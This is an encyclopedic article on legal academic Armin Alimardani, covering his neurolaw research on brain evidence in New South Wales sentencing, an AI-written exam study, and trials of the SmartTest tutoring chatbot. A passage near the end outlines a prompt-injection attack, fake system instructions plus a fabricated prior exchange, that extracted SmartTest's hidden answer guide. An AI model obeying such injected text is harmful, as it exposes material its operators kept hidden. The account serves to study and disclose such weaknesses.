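# Armin Alimardani: career and research on neuroscience, generative AI and the law

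## Education, university posts and the move into AI research

Armin Alimardani is an Australian legal academic who studies what new technologies and brain science mean for the law. Western Sydney University's staff profile, *Doctor Armin Alimardani*, lists him as Senior Lecturer in Law and Emerging Technologies in the School of Law. He is best known for small empirical studies of generative AI in legal education. He put AI-written papers into a criminal law exam that tutors marked blind, tried a tutoring chatbot called SmartTest in class, and checked assignments that students had written with AI. He also coined the phrase "verification drift" to describe how users start out cautious about AI output but come to trust it without checking. His earlier research was in neurolaw, the study of how the law uses and should use neuroscience.

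Alimardani moved from the University of Wollongong (UOW) to Western Sydney University, apparently in mid-2025. In late February of that year, UOW's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* still described him as a member of the UOW law school. On 26 September, Western Sydney republished his opinion piece *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* and listed him in its School of Law.

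His work on AI repeatedly uses the terms generative AI, prompt and hallucination. Generative AI (GenAI) is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces new text in response to a written request. A prompt is that request, along with any instructions or material the user supplies with it. A hallucination is false or invented content that a model, the trained system behind such software, presents as fact. Hallucinations include claims wrongly attributed to real sources, a particular hazard in law, where an argument may depend on what one judgment held.

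### Law degrees in Iran and a doctorate in Sydney

Alimardani comes from Iran and took his first two law degrees there. He began a Bachelor of Law in 2007 and completed a Master of Criminal Law and Criminology in 2014, according to the author's note to *Neuroscience, criminal responsibility and sentencing in an islamic country* (Alimardani, 2018). *About Us*, the team page of the Australian Neurolaw Database, a research project he later joined, lists the same degrees as a BA and an MA. Neither source gives the university or the year he finished the bachelor's degree.

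Alimardani studied information technology alongside law. According to UNSW's *Brain scans and the science of crime* (2016), he was undecided about his direction until he came across criminology and the work of Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian physician who held that criminality was inherited and could be detected in the body. Lombroso's conclusions are now largely controversial, but Alimardani told UNSW that he saw their relevance to current genetic and neuroscientific studies of crime. He also stressed that biology is only one dimension of criminal behaviour, along with environment and psychology.

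His master's thesis was about the relationship between genetics and criminal law, and he turned it into a Persian book, *Genetics and Crime*. The Iranian Students Book Agency chose him as author of the distinguished book of the year in its student section. Alimardani lists Ali M. Ardekani and Mostafa Vahedi as co-authors and dates the book 2015, but his contributor profile on The Conversation, *Armin Alimardani*, gives 2016. The Iranian calendar year runs from March to March, which may explain the difference.

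Alimardani then did his doctorate at UNSW Sydney, from 15 February 2015 to 24 June 2019 according to his University of Wollongong staff profile. In November 2015 he won the Monash Criminology Postgraduate Prize for the most outstanding research presentation at the postgraduate conference of the Australian and New Zealand Society of Criminology. He was also a finalist that year in UNSW's Three Minute Thesis competition.

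Alimardani's prize-winning talk already combined law and computing. He argued that expert witnesses grade an accused person's mental disorder in words such as "mild" or "severe", which different judges and juries interpret differently, so similar cases can end in different sentences. He proposed borrowing fuzzy logic from engineering. Binary logic gives a statement a value of either 0 (false) or 1 (true), while fuzzy logic also allows any value in between, so an expert could place a disorder on a scale instead of choosing an adjective. Experts could still disagree about the number, but a court could see how far apart they were.

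In his thesis, *An empirical study of the use of neuroscientific evidence in sentencing*, Alimardani compared claims in the neurolaw literature with what sentencing courts in New South Wales had done, and found that they did not always match. UNSW's record of the thesis lists Gary Edmond, Allan McCay and Marc De Leeuw alongside him.

Alimardani also worked with McCay on the Australian Neurolaw Database, joining it in 2016 as a doctoral student. The philosopher Nicole Vincent had started the database at Macquarie University in 2011, when her research on criminal law required her to find and analyse cases involving neuroscience. In 2015, Macquarie began collaborating with the University of Sydney's law school, where Sascha Callaghan was studying neuroscience in civil law. The team writes summaries of Australian cases for lawyers and academics. It also codes each case in detail, tracking the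 brain evidence through the proceedings, so that researchers can test hypotheses about the evidence's effect.

Alimardani's 2018 article on Iran shows why such a resource matters. He wanted to know whether Iranian criminal law leaves room for brain evidence, but Iranian courts do not upload their cases to any database, and he judged that finding enough of them was not feasible. He therefore examined what the penal code and Islamic legal sources would permit, and concluded that brain evidence could potentially support an insanity defence or reduce a punishment. He could not report how Iranian judges treat such evidence in practice. He was able to study court practice in Australia, and in 2019 he and Jason Chin published *Neurolaw in Australia*, a systematic review of criminal cases.

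His first listed work on AI was teaching material on ethics and AI for people working in policy, which he developed with colleagues at the Faculty of Transdisciplinary Innovation of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) before his appointment at UOW. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade funded it. Neither university profile gives a date for this work.

### Posts and teaching at Wollongong

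Sources differ on Alimardani's rank at the University of Wollongong. His university profile lists him as Senior Lecturer from 1 January 2022, with no earlier post. However, a profile in The Conversation from about 2023 lists him as Lecturer, as does the university's 2024 announcement of his exam study. He also signed *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam* that year as "Lecturer, School of Law". An undated podcast listing for the Law Society of New South Wales' *Brief Exchange* gives his title as Senior Lecturer at the university.

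Lecturer and senior lecturer are separate grades in Australian universities, so the titles are not interchangeable. Most likely, UOW appointed him Lecturer in January 2022 and promoted him in 2024 or early 2025, and the profile gives his latest title with his original starting date. No page records the promotion.

Alimardani won a teaching award in 2021, the year before the appointment. Both university profiles call it the Faculty of Business and Law's award for Outstanding Contribution to Teaching and Learning. The awards booklet, University of Wollongong's *2021 Vice-Chancellor's Staff Awards* (2021), lists him among the winners in the category for sessional staff, meaning teachers hired on casual contracts, so he was evidently teaching at UOW before he held a continuing post there. He was cited for his "consistently excellent" student evaluations and the sense of community in his classes.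 UOW later made him a Fellow of the Wollongong Academy for Tertiary Teaching and Learning Excellence. In 2022 he received the university's Early-Mid-Career Enabling Grant as chief investigator.

Alimardani coordinated the core subject Criminal Law in the second semester of 2023 and ran his first AI studies using its exam and tutorials. He also created two subjects, the elective Law and Emerging Technologies (LLB3309), which UOW first offered in 2023, and then Artificial Intelligence and the Law (LLB3373). He wrote on UOW's learning and teaching site that he wanted the elective to "future-proof" students by teaching them the basics of technologies they would meet in practice. For generative AI, he started with how to use it and, "more importantly", its limitations. He later used student assignments from the elective in his study of AI errors.

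### Safe-to-Fail AI

In the second quarter of 2022, Alimardani and Emma A. Jane, an associate professor at UNSW, started a generative AI project called Safe-to-Fail AI. *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (Alimardani and Jane, 2025) dates its start to more than six months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The pair opened the site to the public in September 2022. The university's software record, *Safe-to-Fail AI* (Alimardani, 2022), credits them with equal contributions.

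The name comes from an approach to managing complex situations, where the risks of a new step are hard to predict. The approach favours small, exploratory experiments that do little damage if they fail and that people can still learn from. The two academics applied the idea to teaching with AI. They would offer free tools that lecturers could try without writing code, and see what went wrong on a small scale.

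Their reasons were partly about who controls the technology. Scientists and engineers develop most AI applications, and Alimardani and Jane argued that this leaves many scholars in the humanities and social sciences dealing with AI only in abstract terms. Outsiders also cannot easily see how companies built their commercial chatbots or what happens to users' data. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 University of Wollongong article about the project, Alimardani complained of large upfront payments and "opaque data harvesting", and said that non-experts should have more say in how AI develops in education.

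The site's tools included SmartTest, which put a teacher's questions to students and gave immediate feedback on their answers, based on text the teacher had supplied. FAQ 2.0 let a lecturer upload a course outline so that students could ask about it without emailing, and (a)icon was for open-ended conversation. The tools ran on Streamlit, a third-party platform for publishing small applications, which passed each request to one of OpenAI's models and returned the reply. The practical advantage over giving students a prompt to paste into ChatGPT was that teachers could include instructions and model answers in the prompt without students seeing them.

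SmartTest initially used GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 followed instructions poorly and reasoned badly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to a small group of users that included Alimardani and Jane. They moved SmartTest to GPT-4, tested it in classrooms and had it ready before UOW's second semester of 2023, when they ran the trial.

The project set out to give universities an alternative to costly and opaque commercial products, yet its tools depended on a commercial model whose workings Alimardani and Jane could not inspect. They controlled the questions, the instructions and the interface, and could make the site free to use, but they could not control how the model would behave. The project's other stated aim was to evaluate generative AI models for teaching and research independently of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that AI companies publish.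 That aim seems better suited to researchers who rely on a model they do not control. Alimardani's exam study follows directly from it, since he was prompted by doubts about OpenAI's claims for GPT-4's performance on the American bar exam.

The project reached a modest audience. Alimardani reports that the platform had 3,340 unique visitors and was used in tutorials at UOW and UNSW, in staff training and in a workshop for research students. He also describes it as the first project to give educators a growing set of such tools for free. That claim is hard to verify, but the platform launched in September 2022, well before the rush that followed ChatGPT.

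### OpenAI, university policy and collaborators

Alimardani later worked for OpenAI, whose models he had been testing. His University of Wollongong (UOW) profile lists him under non-academic positions as a "Researcher" at OpenAI from 6 May 2024 to 3 January 2025. The biography on the same page describes him as taking part in OpenAI projects "as a consultant". Western Sydney University, UOW's 2024 announcement and his guest biography for *Episode 131* of the legal education podcast Hearsay also use the word "consultant". The two descriptions are compatible, since a consultant can do research, but "consultant" is the safer term for an eight-month position that he held alongside a university job. Neither university has publicly said what the projects were.

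Alimardani's work for OpenAI creates a possible conflict of interest, because he has also tested the company's products. The timing largely removes this concern for the early experiments, since he ran the exam study and the SmartTest trial in the second half of 2023, months before the OpenAI position began. UOW was already describing him as an OpenAI consultant when he published the exam paper, but the paper challenged one of OpenAI's best-known claims. However, he and Jane later reran SmartTest on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and some of that work may have overlapped with the position.

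While studying how students use generative AI, he also sat on UOW's AI Expert Group, which advises the university on its AI policies.

Jane has been his main collaborator on AI, as Chin was on the review of Australian brain evidence. He has also studied how technology is changing the legal profession with Deakin University, in Victoria, and is examining the potential use of AI in sentencing with the University of Brawijaya, in Indonesia. The sentencing project addresses the same problem as his 2015 talk on fuzzy logic, in which he looked to computing for a way to stop similar cases from receiving different sentences.

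## Court decisions: his doctoral research on brain evidence in sentencing

Scholars of neurolaw had debated brain evidence for years before anyone counted how Australian courts used it, and much of that debate relied on theory, small samples of cases and press reports of famous trials. According to the University of Sydney's *Tracking neuroscience's impact in the courtroom* (2015), the number of American cases drawing on neuroscience doubled between 2006 and 2009, but less was known about its impact in Australia. Alimardani's doctorate addressed part of this gap by examining how New South Wales judges use evidence about an offender's brain in sentencing.

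In his thesis, Alimardani sorted the field's claims into predictive, descriptive and normative claims. Predictive claims are about how brain evidence will change the law. In 2004, for example, Greene and Cohen predicted that neuroscience would make human action look mechanical, and that people would then stop believing that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Descriptive claims are about how courts use the evidence now, and normative claims are about how they ought to use it. One normative question, which appears on the front page of the Australian Neurolaw Database, is whether a court should convict someone whose brain injury contributed to the crime.

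Researchers can test claims about what courts do directly against judgments, and can test predictions the same way once enough time has passed. In *Neuroscience and punishment*, McCay and Kennett (2019) looked for signs in Australian cases that courts were abandoning retribution and found none. Alimardani checked seven claims against 214 sentencing decisions. He thought only some of the mismatches were worrying, but concluded that courts and lawyers needed practical guidelines on brain evidence.

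Brain evidence has no agreed definition. It conventionally includes brain imaging, such as CT and MRI scans. The electroencephalogram (EEG) is customarily counted as imaging, although it records electrical activity and produces no picture. Scholars disagree about whether to include evidence from which an expert infers brain damage without a scan, such as a history of head injuries or a poor result on a neuropsychological test. For *An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing* (2023), Alimardani collected both kinds. He analysed the results once for cases with imaging and once for all cases, so that readers could apply whichever definition they preferred.

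### Before trial, at trial and at sentencing

In a broader 2019 review of Australian criminal cases, Alimardani and Chin found that lawyers used neuroscience before trial to argue about whether an accused person was fit to be tried. At trial, lawyers used it to support the insanity defence and the partial defence of substantial impairment, which reduces murder to manslaughter. After a conviction, it could affect the sentence.

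Courts were mostly cautious and used neuroscience to supplement better-established evidence, but the review also found mistakes. Some courts treated neuroscience as "objective", although an expert has to interpret any scan. Some admitted neuroscience evidence when they would have excluded the same opinion as common sense if a psychiatrist had given it.

Alimardani and Chin warned that offering brain evidence at sentencing was risky because it could either raise or lower the punishment. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2019) notes in its summary of their work that most of the cases they read pointed only towards leniency. But they had relatively few cases and did no quantitative analysis, so they could not say how large the risk was.

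### Counting the New South Wales decisions

Those figures come from the 2023 article, which builds partly on the doctoral research and covers 331 decisions. Alimardani searched two general collections of judgments and the Australian Neurolaw Database, using terms ranging from the names of scans and tests to plain phrases such as "head injury". The searches produced 7,255 results, from which he removed duplicates, civil cases, cases about fitness for trial, and cases where the evidence concerned a victim's brain or another part of the offender's body. The abstract dates the remaining decisions to "before 2016", but the stated cut-off was 31 December 2016.

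He then coded each case on more than a hundred points, including the type of evidence, the court, and the sentencing considerations the judge connected with the offender's brain. He piloted the scheme on 60 cases, revised it as problems appeared, and recoded all 60 with the final version. Five judgments dealt with more than one offender who had undergone such an examination, so his totals are for 340 offenders.

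| Effect of the brain evidence on the sentence | All offenders | Offenders with brain imaging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Towards leniency only | 128 | 23 |
| Towards severity only | 1 | 0 |
| Both ways | 18 | 3 |
| No contribution, or unclear | 193 | 38 |
| Total | 340 | 64 |

Brain evidence appeared to contribute to the sentence for 147 of the 340 offenders, or 43%. For 128 of those 147, it pointed only towards leniency. The most common reason, in 81 cases, was general deterrence, because courts regard a person with a brain condition as a poor example for discouraging others. Reduced moral culpability, meaning the offender was less to blame, was a reason in 74.

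Judges seem to have paid attention to most scans that showed something wrong, so the 43% does not necessarily mean that they are unmoved by neuroscience. In more than half of the 64 imaging cases, the scan showed no abnormality or gave an unclear result, and a scan that finds nothing gives a judge no reason to change a sentence. Imaging showed damage in at most 31 cases, and courts took it into account in 26 of them.

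Alimardani found that brain evidence contributed at about the same rate with imaging (41%) as without it (43%), which he tentatively took as evidence against the claim that brain images have a special power over courts. Sascha Callaghan, who had worked on the Australian Neurolaw Database, told LSJ's *Mind over matters* that "seeing is believing" and that visual evidence of damage strongly bolsters a psychiatric opinion. Alimardani's comparison is a weak test of how persuasive an image of real damage is, because the imaging group includes all the scans that found nothing.

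### The double-edged sword

The risk that Alimardani and Chin described is known in neurolaw as the "double-edged sword". A person whose brain damage makes them impulsive may deserve less blame for a crime, but may also be more likely to commit another. The High Court of Australia recognised the problem in 1988 in *Veen v The Queen [No 2]*, observing that the purposes of sentencing "sometimes … point in different directions".

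*R v McCann* (2012) is one of Alimardani's examples. McCann strangled a man with a nylon rope during a struggle and was guilty of manslaughter. CT and MRI scans showed frontal lobe abnormalities and brain shrinkage. Three psychiatrists agreed that his condition made him more likely to misunderstand events, decide badly and act on impulse, so the court gave less weight to retribution and general deterrence. But the court also reasoned that the frontal lobe damage increased his risk of reoffending because it was irreversible. Although the psychiatrists disagreed about that risk, the court concluded that McCann was highly likely to be violent after release and was a danger to society.

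Cases like McCann's were uncommon, and only one offender's brain evidence supported only a harsher sentence. In *Ngati v The Queen* (2014), tests put an armed robber's IQ between 52 and 66. He had planned his crimes and knew they were wrong, so the courts found that his impairment had not caused them. They treated it only as a sign that he might offend again.

Alimardani concludes from these figures that the double-edged sword claim is inconsistent with practice in New South Wales, but this is slightly too strong. Brain evidence supported severity, alone or alongside leniency, for 19 offenders. They are 6% of the whole sample but 13% of those whose brain evidence contributed to the sentence. In another six cases, he could not tell whether the evidence supported a harsher sentence. If it did in all six, the 13% would rise to about 17%. Leniency would still be far more likely, but a defence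 lawyer would have to take the risk of a harsher sentence into account.

Under *Veen [No 2]*, however, a court cannot use an offender's dangerousness to justify a heavier penalty than it would have imposed on someone without the abnormality. Reduced culpability can lower the whole range of proportionate sentences, while the risk of reoffending can only move a sentence within that range. In principle, then, brain evidence can at worst cancel the reduction in sentence it would otherwise have brought at this stage.

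That protection applies only to the sentence itself. Under the Crimes (High Risk Offenders) Act 2006, the Supreme Court of New South Wales can keep a dangerous sex offender or violent offender in custody after the sentence ends. In *R v Ray* (2013), the judge gave a murderer with suspected frontal damage a small reduction for reduced culpability, then warned him that he could stay in prison for life if he refused rehabilitation. Alimardani left decisions under this Act out of his sample because they are not part of sentencing and most were inconclusive. His count therefore omits an area where brain evidence of dangerousness could seriously harm an offender.

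Alimardani had described a similar danger in Iranian law in a 2018 article. Iran's penal code, he explains, fixes the punishment for three of its four categories of crime, including *qisas*, or retaliation, under which the penalty for murder is death. In these categories, brain damage could help a defendant only if it were severe enough to establish insanity, so a murderer who fell just short of that would still face execution. Judges have discretion over the fourth category, *ta'zir*, which covers most punishments in the code. There, brain damage could reduce a sentence, and no provision allows it to increase one. But if experts consider a defendant dangerous after a successful insanity defence, the state can detain that person indefinitely for treatment.

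The Iranian code refers to mental conditions but doesn't mention the brain. Where legislation leaves a gap, judges can turn to the legal opinions of senior clerics, so Alimardani looked at what five of them had said about genetic evidence in 2012. All five rejected it for fixed punishments. Three accepted it as a reason for leniency under *ta'zir* and two did not, which suggests that similar defendants could receive different sentences depending on which cleric the judge follows. Alimardani acknowledges that the clerics' views on genetic evidence are only a rough guide to what they would say about brain scans.

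Later work partly supports his reading of the code. In *Criminal Responsibility and Mental Disorders*, Salari and Qomashi (2024) argue that Iranian law needs to recognise diminished responsibility under *ta'zir*, and like Alimardani they find *qisas* a problem. But they think *hadd*, the category of mandatory religious punishments, may leave room for diminished responsibility, where Alimardani saw none short of insanity.

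### What judgments leave out

The biggest weakness in the New South Wales figures is that lawyers can withhold brain evidence. In *Sumpton v The Queen* (2016), a man convicted of murder and arson appealed partly on the basis of a psychiatrist's report that he probably had alcohol-related brain damage. His previous lawyers had chosen not to give the report to the sentencing court. The appeal court thought one of their main reasons was the psychiatrist's warning that the man might reoffend if he kept drinking.

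If many lawyers do the same, the count leaves out cases in which brain evidence would have hurt the offender. Alimardani acknowledges the problem and says it is unclear how many such cases there are. His results are therefore good evidence of what happens when a lawyer has already judged a report worth offering. They are weaker support for his advice to defence lawyers on whether to offer one, since the results may look favourable because lawyers were cautious about which reports they offered.

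Courts also do not publish every decision online, and the databases are especially incomplete for the lower courts. Alimardani argues that the available cases still matter because later courts can cite them. A published judgment may summarise an expert's report too briefly to show what the expert said, and it will not record a judge's unconscious bias or the influence of the media. Alimardani also had to interpret the judgments, and no second researcher coded the cases independently to check his reading.

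A reader also can't tell what the sentence would have been without the brain evidence, since judges weigh it together with everything else. The article's closest comparison is *Carroll v The Queen* (2012), about a man with head injuries who slashed another man with a knife. The first court did not address whether his brain damage might have contributed and sentenced him to eight years and three months. The appeal court held that his injuries deserved significant weight and reduced the sentence to six years. But it also reconsidered other factors, so the brain evidence cannot explain the whole difference.

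Experiments can isolate the effect of brain evidence by changing the evidence while keeping the case the same. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) lists several mock-juror experiments in which brain evidence did not change the sentence. Some of them asked people to choose between death and life imprisonment, which is a very different task from setting a term of years, as a New South Wales judge does. The experiments still show why it is unsafe to assume that evidence changed the outcome just because a court mentioned it.

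Page (2017), in *The Criminal Mind*, gives another reason to think the effect may be small. She found that judges in six New South Wales cases resisted reducing a sentence for cognitive impairment unless the offender had something else in their favour, such as a guilty plea. Her finding is compatible with Alimardani's, because he counted whether the evidence favoured a lighter or heavier sentence and could not measure how much it changed the sentence.

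Evidence from other countries is mixed. Alimardani cites the American legal scholar Deborah Denno, who called the double-edged sword a myth in 2015 after studying US cases. He also cites a Dutch study of 231 cases involving brain or genetic evidence, in which courts explicitly discussed neuroscience in relation to future offending in only 15. By contrast, according to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, an analysis of 133 Canadian cases found that brain evidence suggested diminished capacity but also tended to make offenders seem more dangerous, partly because of a view that brain injuries can be managed but not cured. The New South Wales result may therefore depend on local law and on the kinds of brain damage that come before the courts. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Article of Interest Academic Chapter Examines the Use of Neuroscience Evidence* describes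 Denno's later comparison of six countries, including Australia, which focuses on brain injury.

Alimardani suggests that brain evidence favours leniency partly because experts find it easier to explain past behaviour than to predict what someone will do years later. Researchers have begun combining brain data with AI to forecast reoffending. If their methods improve, he expects that courts might more often use the same kind of evidence to justify harsher sentences. His sample ends in 2016, so it could not show such a change.

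## Classroom tests: AI exam papers and a tutoring chatbot

Alimardani's exam study began with a claim about the bar exam, which American law graduates take to get a licence to practise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release a few months earlier, had scored in the bottom 10%. Alimardani wondered whether students could now copy their assignments into a chatbot and ace them. But he had used the models himself and thought that they "don't always seem that smart", as he put it in University of Wollongong's *What happens when law students go head-to-head with GenAI?*

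OpenAI's figure was doubtful even for the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, pointed out that the exam's organisers publish no percentiles and that OpenAI gave no source for its own. GPT-4's score comes close to the 90th percentile on a chart from the February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Among July candidates, GPT-4 would have been at about the 68th percentile, and among first-time candidates at about the 62nd. Its written answers pulled it down. Against the July group it reached the 86th percentile on multiple-choice questions but only the 48th on essays. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower overall figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

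### Ten AI papers among 225 students

Alimardani tested the models on the criminal law final he set at Wollongong in late 2023. The three-hour supervised exam was marked out of 60. In one section, students read a case study and assessed how likely a prosecution was to succeed. The other section consisted of a short essay and short-answer questions.

Alimardani generated ten answers using OpenAI's models and Google's Bard. For five of them he pasted in only the exam question, as a student making the least effort might do. For the other five he added detailed instructions on how to construct an answer, along with course material such as lecture transcripts and slides. He and a research assistant then copied all ten by hand into official exam booklets, invented names and student numbers, and mixed them with the papers of 225 real students. Five tutors each unknowingly marked two AI papers. Afterwards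 he told them what they had marked and interviewed them.

The students averaged about 66%. Of the five AI papers made without special prompts, three failed and two barely passed. Alimardani reported that, on average, these five scored higher than 4.3% of the students. The five papers made with prompts and course material scored 50%, 51.7%, 60%, 73.3% and 78%. They averaged about 63%, slightly below the class average, and on average scored higher than 39.9% of the students. None of the ten AI papers scored higher than 90% of the class.

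Better prompting therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, although the design can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the lecture material. A student with access to the course website could have supplied both.

The AI papers' results also depended on the type of question. According to the abstract of *Generative artificial intelligence vs. law students* (2024), Alimardani's paper on the experiment, the AI papers fell below the student average on questions that needed detailed legal and critical analysis. On the essay and open-ended questions, all ten did better than the students. This is easier to reconcile with the bar exam results because many bar exam "essays" are legal problems in which candidates apply rules to a set of facts.

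None of the tutors suspected that any paper was AI-generated, and three said they would probably have missed the AI papers even if they had been typed. But markers have little reason to suspect AI in a handwritten paper from a supervised exam, so this is weaker evidence of how well tutors would spot it if they were looking for it. Alimardani and Jane had also warned in The Conversation in February 2023 that software for detecting AI-written text was unreliable.

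Alimardani had expected hallucinations, but none of the ten papers contained invented legal principles. They lost marks for omissions. He called this a problem of "alignment", meaning how well a model's output matches its user's instructions and intentions. In AI safety, the word usually refers more broadly to whether an AI system's behaviour stays consistent with human values, which an exam like this does not test. Alimardani guessed from the answers that developers had tuned the models to answer cautiously and in less detail.

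Alimardani's weakest inference is that students who simply copied the exam question into an OpenAI model "would have a 50 per cent chance of passing". According to InnovationAus' *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks*, this figure is based on four unprompted papers written by OpenAI's models, two of which passed. Bard wrote the fifth unprompted paper, which failed with 17 out of 60.

Two passes in four attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%, which is compatible with almost always failing or almost always passing. Even that range assumes that the four papers were repeated attempts at the same thing, when they came from more than one model. Both passes were also marginal, so a slightly stricter tutor could have reduced the 50% pass rate to 25% or zero. Alimardani did describe the sample as small, but the 50% pass rate should not guide expectations about an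 exam. A safer conclusion is that all of the unprompted papers landed near the bottom of the class, since the best of them beat only 14.7% of the students.

The study came out on 24 September 2024, according to Doraisamy's *Can GenAI outperform Australian law students* (2024). By then Alimardani was consulting for OpenAI, and the company had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o. He nevertheless wrote in the present tense that AI "isn't close to replacing humans" in demanding tasks such as this exam.

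### Newer models on law exams

Newer models soon made that conclusion outdated. At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave their own final exams to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo, a successor to the model in Alimardani's study, had earlier earned grades between B+ and D. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), OpenAI's o3 took eight finals in spring 2025 and earned three A+s and no grade below a B.

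Some of o3's lower grades had simple explanations. Its administrative law answer, for example, missed that the Supreme Court had overruled a central case, because the decision was not in its training data. However, the Maryland professors did not use blind marking, Alimardani's main safeguard. They planned to mark AI papers "truly blindly" only in a later semester, so knowing which answers came from o3 could have affected the grades they gave. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement over GPT-4-turbo, which the same group had graded.

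In spring 2026 the professors repeated the exercise with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. It did not noticeably outperform o3 and may have done slightly worse, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They suggested a plateau but warned that their small sample might just be noisy. A grading curve also stops at A+, so it cannot measure how far a model exceeds the best student. A plateau at this level would still be far above the 2023 results.

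Written legal analysis remained harder for AI than multiple choice in some tests. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four objective exams. All five graders gave the human answers higher marks on a written paper about practice and procedure, but three of the five gave Gemini the higher mark on a paper about advocacy and ethics. The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025) noted that a team at ETH Zürich built a much larger test from 340 law exams and still described long-form legal reasoning as a key challenge. So the weakness Alimardani found partly persisted, but it no longer kept the best models below the average student.

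### How SmartTest worked

Alimardani and Jane built a chatbot, SmartTest, to teach students how to answer law questions, a task that a model may do badly even if it can answer the questions itself. They tested it over five cycles in criminal law tutorials at Wollongong, during the same semester as the exam study, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had frozen in June 2023.

The teacher first wrote a prompt containing instructions for the model, the questions, and an answer guide. SmartTest kept this text hidden in a "system prompt", which the model receives with every conversation. The student then opened the conversation and answered a question in ordinary language. The model compared the answer with the guide and wrote a reply. If the student was wrong or stuck, the model was supposed to give a hint and let them try again before revealing the answer.

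The prompt's instructions had become specific by the last cycle, when Alimardani and Jane told the model to imagine marking each answer out of ten. If an answer was worth seven to nine, the model had to treat it as "almost correct", encourage the student and offer another attempt. If it was worth less, the model had to give a hint. If a student asked a related question, the model had to answer only from background text in the prompt, and otherwise send the student to a tutor.

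The first three cycles used problem scenarios that required students to identify each element of an offence or defence, state the law, and argue from the facts. The last two cycles used short-answer questions, and SmartTest led the conversation. In Cycle 5, it could also follow a wrong answer with another question on the same topic, which was the closest the trial came to personalised learning.

The university's ethics rules kept Alimardani and Jane out of the room and limited each session to ten minutes. Students took part voluntarily and anonymously. Tutors went through the correct answers with the class afterwards so students didn't have to rely on the chatbot's answers.

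### What went wrong in the tutorials

Alimardani and Jane read the conversations and counted those with at least one error.

| Cycle | Type of question | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Short problem scenario | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Short answers | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Short answers | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |

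They counted a reply as an error if it contained false information, failed to correct a wrong or partial answer, or was confusing. This included replies that praised a wrong answer before stating the right one, since a student might stop reading after the praise. They did not count replies that gave the answer away too early, although this happened often and defeated much of the purpose of a tutor that offers hints. The share of conversations that fell short as teaching was therefore probably higher than the error percentages.

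In one conversation, SmartTest praised a correct answer and then asked how much a court would reduce the sentence of an offender who pleaded guilty at least 14 days before trial. The student typed "yay", apparently in response to the praise. SmartTest treated this as an answer, called it absolutely correct, and supplied the 10% figure itself.

The error rate fell sharply in the last two cycles, but several things had changed at once. The questions were shorter, SmartTest led the conversation, and Alimardani and Jane had become better at writing prompts. From Cycle 3 they also set the model's "temperature", which controls how much its wording varies, to zero. That setting cannot have been the main reason for the fall, because 39.5% of the conversations in Cycle 3 still contained an error.

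Both errors in Cycle 5 came from a question whose correct answer was "specific deterrence and rehabilitation". Two students answered "rehabilitation" first and then just "deterrence", and SmartTest accepted this as complete. When other students began with "deterrence", it told them to try again or corrected them. Alimardani and Jane had tested many replies beforehand but had not thought of that order. With only 32 conversations, the true error rate for this exercise could plausibly have been between about 1% and 21%.

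The format that worked best required answers of only a few words and very little analysis, whereas law students mainly need practice with problems like those in the first three cycles. Alimardani and Jane advise against using such chatbots as trusted tutors for questions with a definite answer. They think chatbots could still support critical thinking on questions with no single right answer. That may be true, but their trial didn't test this, because every question they used came with an answer guide.

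They also object that preparing the chatbot for a small or medium-sized course might take a teacher longer than giving the feedback, a problem they call a productivity paradox. They sometimes revised a prompt more than 20 times before a class, and it could still fail with real students.

As in the exam study, hallucinations were rarer than Alimardani had expected, and getting the model to follow instructions was the larger problem. He and Jane attribute the fewer hallucinations to the prompt, which supplied the relevant law so that the model had to reason about it but not recall it. This is plausible for SmartTest, but it cannot explain why the exam papers made without any course material also contained no invented legal principles.

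Hiding the answer guide was not fully secure either. In a separate experiment, Alimardani and Jane pasted in a message written to look like new system instructions, followed by a made-up conversation in which SmartTest had already obeyed them. SmartTest refused several times before complying, then listed all its questions and answers when asked. The same method worked on newer models.

Fifty-five students answered at least part of a survey at the end of the semester. Their favourite feature was instant feedback, which 42 of them chose. But 17 of the 33 who ranked types of feedback put a tutor's comments first, even with a delay of a day or more, and only nine put SmartTest first. Thirty-five of 46 wanted to keep the chatbot if the alternative was no such exercise.

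Only five of 43 students disagreed that they felt confident in SmartTest's accuracy, although 36% of conversations contained an error. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the confident students were the ones who received bad feedback. Still, the results suggest that satisfaction is a poor measure of a chatbot's accuracy.

### Are newer models better tutors?

Alimardani and Jane later tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. They took five conversations in which the 2023 model had performed badly, restored each one up to the point of failure, and had every model write the next reply three times. They scored these replies, along with fresh replies from the 2023 model, out of five.

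| Model | Average difference from the 2023 model, in points |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | +2.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | +1.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | +1.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | +0.6 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | +0.1 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | −0.7 |

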